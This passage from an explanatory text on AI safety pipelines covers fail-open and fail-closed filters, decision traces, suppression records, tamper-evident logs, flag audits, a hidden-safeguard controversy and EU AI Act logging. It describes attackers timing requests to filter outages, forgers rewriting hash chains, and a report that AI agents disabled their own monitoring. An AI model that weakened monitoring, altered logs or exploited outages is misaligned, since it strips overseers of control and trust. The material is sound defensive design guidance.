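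Azure's content filter fails open. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has status code 200, the same as a normal answer, and the only sign of the failure is an error object among the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. An application that does so can fail closed by withholding the answer, but one that checks only the status code will deliver unfiltered text as if it had passed the filter.

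The OpenAI Guardrails library also fails open by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, if a check raises an error, the library reports that the check found no violation, and the request continues. Developers can choose a strict mode that raises the error instead. The documentation calls the default "Fail-Safe" and the strict mode "Fail-Secure", so a developer who knows "fail-safe" from Saltzer and Schroeder could expect the default to block the request.

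OpenAI's example of such an error is an invalid model name, which, unlike a brief outage, would not go away by itself. If someone mistypes the name of the model that runs the check, the default setting switches the check off for every request until somebody notices. In strict mode, the same typo would stop the whole service, so the company would probably fix it within minutes.

Mend's *Error handling* describes a guardrail library that also fails open by default, letting a request continue when a check does not run, but marks the result as unchecked. The application can then distinguish "no violation found" from "not checked" and apply its own rule to unchecked requests.

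### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter is down 0.5% of the time, or about seven minutes a day. If requests arrive evenly, 5,000 come in during those minutes.

| During the outage | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 5 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 4,995 |

Failing closed is justified only if letting through a harmful request is more than 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. In the earlier example, which had a working filter and the same share of harmful requests, refusing flagged requests was justified when a missed harm was more than about 11 times as bad. The threshold is higher without a filter because the system can stop the harmful requests only by refusing every request.

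The harm from failing open also depends on the other safeguards. If the generating model refuses 69% of harmful requests by itself, as the unguarded model did in the SAFESHIELD tests, it answers about 1.6 of the 5, and the break-even rises to about 3,200. Even a working filter that catches 90% of harmful requests misses about 100 a day in this example, so a daily seven-minute outage adds less than 5% to that number.

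Based on these figures, failing open is the better choice for many ordinary products, but the figures are based on harmful requests arriving at the usual rate. Notes for CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, point out that if a firewall failed open, an attacker could get past it just by waiting for it to crash or making it crash. If attackers noticed the outage and sent 200 of the day's 1,000 harmful requests during those seven minutes, the break-even would fall to about 25.

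Long-lasting errors are even worse. If the typo in the model name went unnoticed for a day, all 1,000 harmful requests would pass unchecked, as many as ordinary outages would let through in 200 days.

Failing open is defensible for a writing assistant whose filter mainly catches rude language, because a few rude replies do less damage than thousands of refusals. It is hard to defend for a filter that blocks help with weapons, or for an agent that can make payments or delete records. During an outage, a company can't refuse only the weapons requests, because it needs the filter to identify them. It has to decide whether to fail open for each product, model or tool as a whole.

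### Between open and closed

Many failures are brief, so the simplest response is to retry the check. If each check fails independently 0.5% of the time, a single retry reduces the number of unchecked requests from 5,000 a day to 25, and a harmful request would go unchecked only about once every 40 days. Retrying is much less useful when the whole service is down, or when a message is so long that the check times out every time.

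For longer outages, a company can keep a simpler backup check or send all traffic to a less capable model. Suppose the backup catches 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also, as before, that the weaker model gives attackers a tenth as much help and harms each harmless user a fifth as much as a refusal would. The table shows the total daily harm from the outage, counting a false refusal as 1 and a missed harm as R.

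| Response to the outage | Cost | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 5R | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Backup check | 2R + 100 | 120 | 300 | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| Weaker model | 0.5R + 999 | 1,004 | 1,049 | 1,499 | 5,999 |
| Fail closed | 4,995 | 4,995 | 4,995 | 4,995 | 4,995 |

The backup check is the best choice when R is between about 33 and 600, and the weaker model is best between about 600 and 8,000. Outside those ranges, failing open or closed does less harm. The exact limits depend on the invented rates, but a company that considers only failing open or closed would miss a better option over a wide range of harms.

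The backup must not share a point of failure with the main filter, such as a server or provider. A list of patterns stored in the application is crude, but it does not depend on an outside service.

An agent gives its developer more choices, because the developer can restrict its actions without restricting conversation. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the documentation for a commercial security product, describes a guard that denies a tool call by default when it cannot complete its check, but lets the user's text through when it cannot complete its screening. During an outage, the agent can still talk but cannot use the guarded tools. A developer could also let the agent read files and search while blocking payments and outgoing email.

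A person can also do the missing check. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier reviews actions. According to finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, if the classifier times out or returns an unreadable answer, the mode blocks the action and asks the user to confirm it manually. An unreliable classifier therefore leads to more prompts, which makes careless approvals more likely.

For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block an action if its review times out or becomes unavailable. The run doesn't have to be lost, because OpenAI's kit can save an agent's state while it waits for approval and resume from the same point later. Pausing works better for tasks that can wait, such as a report due tomorrow, than for live customer chats.

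Refusal is not always safe, however. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of systems whose purpose is to use information. If such a system denies a request, the user keeps the access they already had and is no worse off. But when software controls physical objects, denial can leave people unable to stop something dangerous. Massacci's examples include a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. An attack cut off its internet connection, and the controllers restarted repeatedly to restore the connection until the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand.

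The pharmacy's chatbot controls nothing physical, but a bare error message could also leave a parent guessing the dose. The chatbot can fail closed and still show a fixed message with phone numbers for a helpline and the pharmacist. Staff can write and check that message in advance, so it doesn't depend on the model or the filter.

An agent that stops mid-task can cause trouble too. If the safeguard fails after the prescriptions agent has cancelled an old order but before it has placed the new one, blocking every further action leaves the patient without medicine. The developer could have the agent place the new order before cancelling the old one, or have ordinary code restore the old order when a run stops early.

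## Recording flags, clearances and suppressions

Whichever position a company takes, some flags don't change what the user receives. Such a flag may be a false alarm that the system rightly set aside or a real warning that it lost, and the answer alone often doesn't show which. To find out, the company needs a record that the system made at the time.

### What a Decision Trace contains

SAFESHIELD keeps such a record for every request, which Zhou and colleagues call a *Decision Trace*. Each step that makes a decision adds these elements:

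| Element | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Which decision the step made: admission, routing, evidence or release |
| Policy | The rule, threshold or classifier verdict behind the decision |
| Evidence | What the step consulted, such as matched patterns, passages or similarity scores |
| Outcome | The decision itself, such as "reject" or "release" |
| Context | The request's number, the time and technical details |

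In one of the paper's two sample records, the system blocks a request to ignore its instructions. The record includes the rule that matched and a processing time of 0 milliseconds, because the request never reached the language model. In the other, a user asks for the capital of France. The record shows that the moderator judged the question safe, the router classified it as a general question, and the system released the answer after 917 milliseconds.

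Zhou and colleagues keep a record of passes because letting a request continue is also a decision. Investigators can use this record to find the step that should have stopped a harmful answer, and a company needs it to calculate what share of requests a rule blocks. SAFESHIELD mishandled 102 of the 600 scenarios in its designers' own test, and the traces make it possible to locate the step where each error first appeared. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether human auditors find the traces usable.

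A trace can contain only what the system computed and stored. If a match with SAFESHIELD's list of harmless patterns made the system skip its other detectors, the trace would look like an ordinary pass. A company could run those detectors anyway and record any flags they raise.

### What to add when a flag does not prevail

The Decision Trace has no element for who lifted a flag. SAFESHIELD has little need of one, since its rejections at admission are binding. Pipelines that allow clearing or overruling need a further entry, a *suppression record*, for each flag that did not prevail. For the pharmacy's paracetamol question, it could look like this:

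| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 48,213; 3 December 2026, 16:02:11 |
| Original flag | Level 2, from the check on retrieved text, version 4 |
| Evidence for the flag | A leaflet passage about overdoses |
| What happened | Flag cleared, answer released |
| Lifted by | Release check, version 12 |
| Authority | Rule 7: the release check may clear flags that come only from approved leaflets |
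| Information available | The question, the leaflet, the draft reply and the router's note |
| Reason | The reply gives the safe dose and a helpline number, and no toxic amount |
| What followed | Entry 48,377: no further flag in this conversation after 24 hours |

The authority field helps reviewers tell whether a component made a bad judgement or lacked permission to make the decision. For example, if the release check cleared a weapons flag under rule 7, the entry would show a permission fault in the pipeline even if the request was harmless. The version numbers help reviewers trace errors that begin after an update.

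A recorded reason needs more caution if a language model wrote it, because the model may produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with its decision. Reviewers should also have the inputs and scores so they can rerun the check. The time a human reviewer spends on each case is worth recording, because someone who clears 40 flags in two minutes is probably not reading them.

A generating model can overrule an advisory flag without mentioning it. The system can still record this if ordinary code logs every flagged request that gets an answer other than a refusal. The log will also include flags that no code acted on, and cases where the flag made the answer more careful, which a reviewer has to separate out afterwards.

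### A log that reveals alterations

People with access to a log may have reasons to change it, especially after an accident. Containment AI (2026), a vendor, warns that whoever controls the infrastructure can edit ordinary application logs unnoticed. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable by using a *hash*, a short code that a formula computes from a text. Any change to the text almost certainly produces a different hash, and with a good formula nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same hash.

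Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁),

where H is the formula and ‖ joins the new entry to the previous hash. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check on retrieved text raises a level 2 flag | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Release check clears the flag | 7c1e | b42a |
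| 3 | User receives the answer | b42a | 19f0 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Pharmacist clears the flag". The entry's hash becomes, say, e35d, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, b42a. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

A more careful forger would also recalculate entry 3, giving it a final hash of, say, 5d88. The chain would then be consistent again, and nobody could detect the forgery unless someone else had kept a copy of 19f0. If the company sent its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, an insider could rewrite only the entries made since the last copy without being detected. A mismatch with the auditor's copy shows that something changed but doesn't restore the original, so the company also needs a backup.

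The method does not detect events that the system never recorded or entries that were false when written. If the release check clears a flag and its logging code crashes, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Comparing totals can expose such gaps. If the pipeline handled 100,000 requests and the log covers 99,940, 60 are missing. A stricter design withholds each answer until its log entry is confirmed as stored. This applies the fail-closed principle to the log, so the system likewise refuses requests when the log is down.

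### Keeping the generating model away from the log

The generating model must not be able to edit the log or turn it off. Otherwise, an attacker who can influence the model could make it remove the evidence. Agents can also interfere with monitoring without being attacked. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

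The logging code can run as a separate process that only adds entries. An agent's permissions should exclude the log's files, its settings and the code that sends events to the log. This last restriction is easy to overlook when the agent's job is to edit the company's software, so a person should approve any change that affects logging.

The model may still supply a reason for overruling a flag. The logging code can store the reason as a quotation, labelled as the model's output, next to facts that the code collected itself. An attacker may have influenced the wording, so any language model that helps review the log should treat these quotations as untrusted data.

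### Auditing the cleared flags

Suppose a service clears 10,000 flags a month. Reviewers read a random sample of 200 and decide that 12 of the clearances, or 6%, were wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.033.

The true share is therefore probably between 2.7% and 9.3%, or about 270 to 930 wrongly cleared flags a month. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many reviews. How much error is tolerable depends on what was flagged, since the high end might be tolerable for rude jokes but even the low end would be alarming for weapons requests.

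A random sample works much less well when wrong clearances are rare. In the earlier example of a cascade with a loose first stage, the second check cleared 9,498 flags, 8 of which were for harmful requests. A random sample of 200 would miss all 8 about 84% of the time. Even if the sample contained no errors, the true rate of wrong clearances could be as high as about 1.5%, or roughly 140 harmful requests.

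The company can find more of these errors by concentrating on the riskiest clearances. If 6 of the 8 were among the 500 cleared flags with the highest original scores, a random sample of 200 from those 500 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers should still read some low-scoring cases, since a classifier can give a low score to an unfamiliar attack. To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to weight each group's result by the group's size.

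If reviewers read all 9,498 clearances and wrongly objected to 2% of the justified ones, they would raise about 190 mistaken objections and at most 8 correct ones. A second reviewer should therefore examine each suspected error. Mixing in flags that stood, and hiding the outcome until the reviewer has decided, also helps keep the system's decision from influencing the reviewer.

Clearance rates for individual rules can show where to look first. Here is an invented example:

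| Rule that raised the flag | Flags this month | Cleared last month | Cleared this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet mentions overdose | 4,000 | 96% | 97% |
| Possible self-harm | 600 | 20% | 40% |
| Help with a weapon | 40 | 0% | 5% |

The leaflet rule probably produces little except extra work, but a lenient second check would give the same high rate, so reviewers have to read a sample to tell which is the cause. The self-harm rate has doubled, which is too large a change to be chance with 600 flags. The cause may be a new version of the check, a change in who uses the service, or wording that gets past the check. Only two weapons flags were cleared, so a person can read both.

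The same reviews can help a company decide whether its generating model should be able to overrule flags. Reviewers can measure how often the model overrules false alarms and how often it overrules correct flags. To calculate either rate, they also need a sample of the flags that the model followed.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

An internal log is no help to a user who doesn't know that a flag changed the answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to let flags change some answers without telling the user. The model's system card, which describes its safety tests and safeguards, announced limits on requests for help with building frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure.

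Fable would keep answering these requests, but less effectively and without telling the user, whereas its fallback for biology and cybersecurity was visible. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording, which named possible methods such as modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

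The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons for restricting these requests. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it also wanted a technical barrier against the developers most willing to break those terms.

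*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a separate reason Anthropic gave for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", but wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its power to use the visible filters, even if they frustrated users. WinBuzzer reported a warning from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, that hidden degradation could damage many kinds of work, including his own. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported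 that others feared academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected more broadly that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Making the safeguard visible does not answer this objection. Willison also welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

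Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. It also warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

Secrecy makes each false alarm worse, though the concern about probing was reasonable. An engineer may build on a weakened answer when a refusal would have let them look elsewhere. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost evidence of how often its classifier was wrong. Customers' logs would have recorded the weakened answers as Fable's normal work, and tests of the model would have contained the same error.

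A company can tell users that a safeguard changed their answer, and what kind of request the safeguard covers, without revealing the score or the wording that triggered it. There is less reason to tell them about a flag that had no effect, and logging it is enough. A parent who asks about paracetamol gains little from learning that a program briefly flagged the question as a possible suicide risk, and an attacker could use such notices to test different wordings.

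### How long to keep the text

Reviewers can judge a clearance far better if they can read the conversation, but conversations can include health problems, business secrets and suicidal thoughts. A log of self-harm flags would be especially damaging if it leaked.

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, a single classifier raised 1,089 flags. If the company kept the text of only the flagged requests, it would store about 99% fewer messages, but it would delete the 10 harmful requests that the classifier missed. Keeping a random 1% of the unflagged requests would add 989 messages and have only about a 10% chance of including any of those 10. A company that wants to find missed misuse therefore has a reason to keep the text of all requests for a limited time.

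Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. WinBuzzer reports that it kept this data for safety monitoring, not model training. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators responded by withholding their private prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because they would have exposed its private test set. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

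A retention policy meant to improve safety reduced independent scrutiny of the model. Evaluators are a few identifiable organisations, so a company could exempt them from text retention by contract and have them keep their own logs. The exemption would be somewhat risky because an attacker might take over an evaluator's account.

For other users, a company can keep the decision records longer than the text. Deleting a message from a tamper-evident log would break the log's hash chain, so the company can store the message elsewhere, put only its hash in the log, and delete the message after 30 days. Short messages are easy to guess, so the company should add a random number to the message before calculating the hash and delete that number along with the message. Once the message is deleted, auditors can still count the clearances under each rule, but they can no longer judge whether an individual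 clearance was right.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside both groups. The pharmacy's chatbot could be covered if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

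*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Containment AI puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

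The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* compares the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) contains several exceptions. Systems on the market before the rules apply must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission may limit particular duties, including logging, for AI in products whose safety laws give equivalent protection. The amendment moves machinery out of the act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must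 add corresponding requirements to machinery law.

Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, but not for most other systems. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last field is the closest Article 12 comes to requiring a record of who cleared a flag. The article does not explicitly require tamper-evident logs.

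*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those logs may not show. For example, a hiring system's log could contain an applicant's file, a bias warning and the rejection, but not whether a recruiter read the warning. A suppression record would add the recruiter's identity, authority and reason for suppressing the warning.
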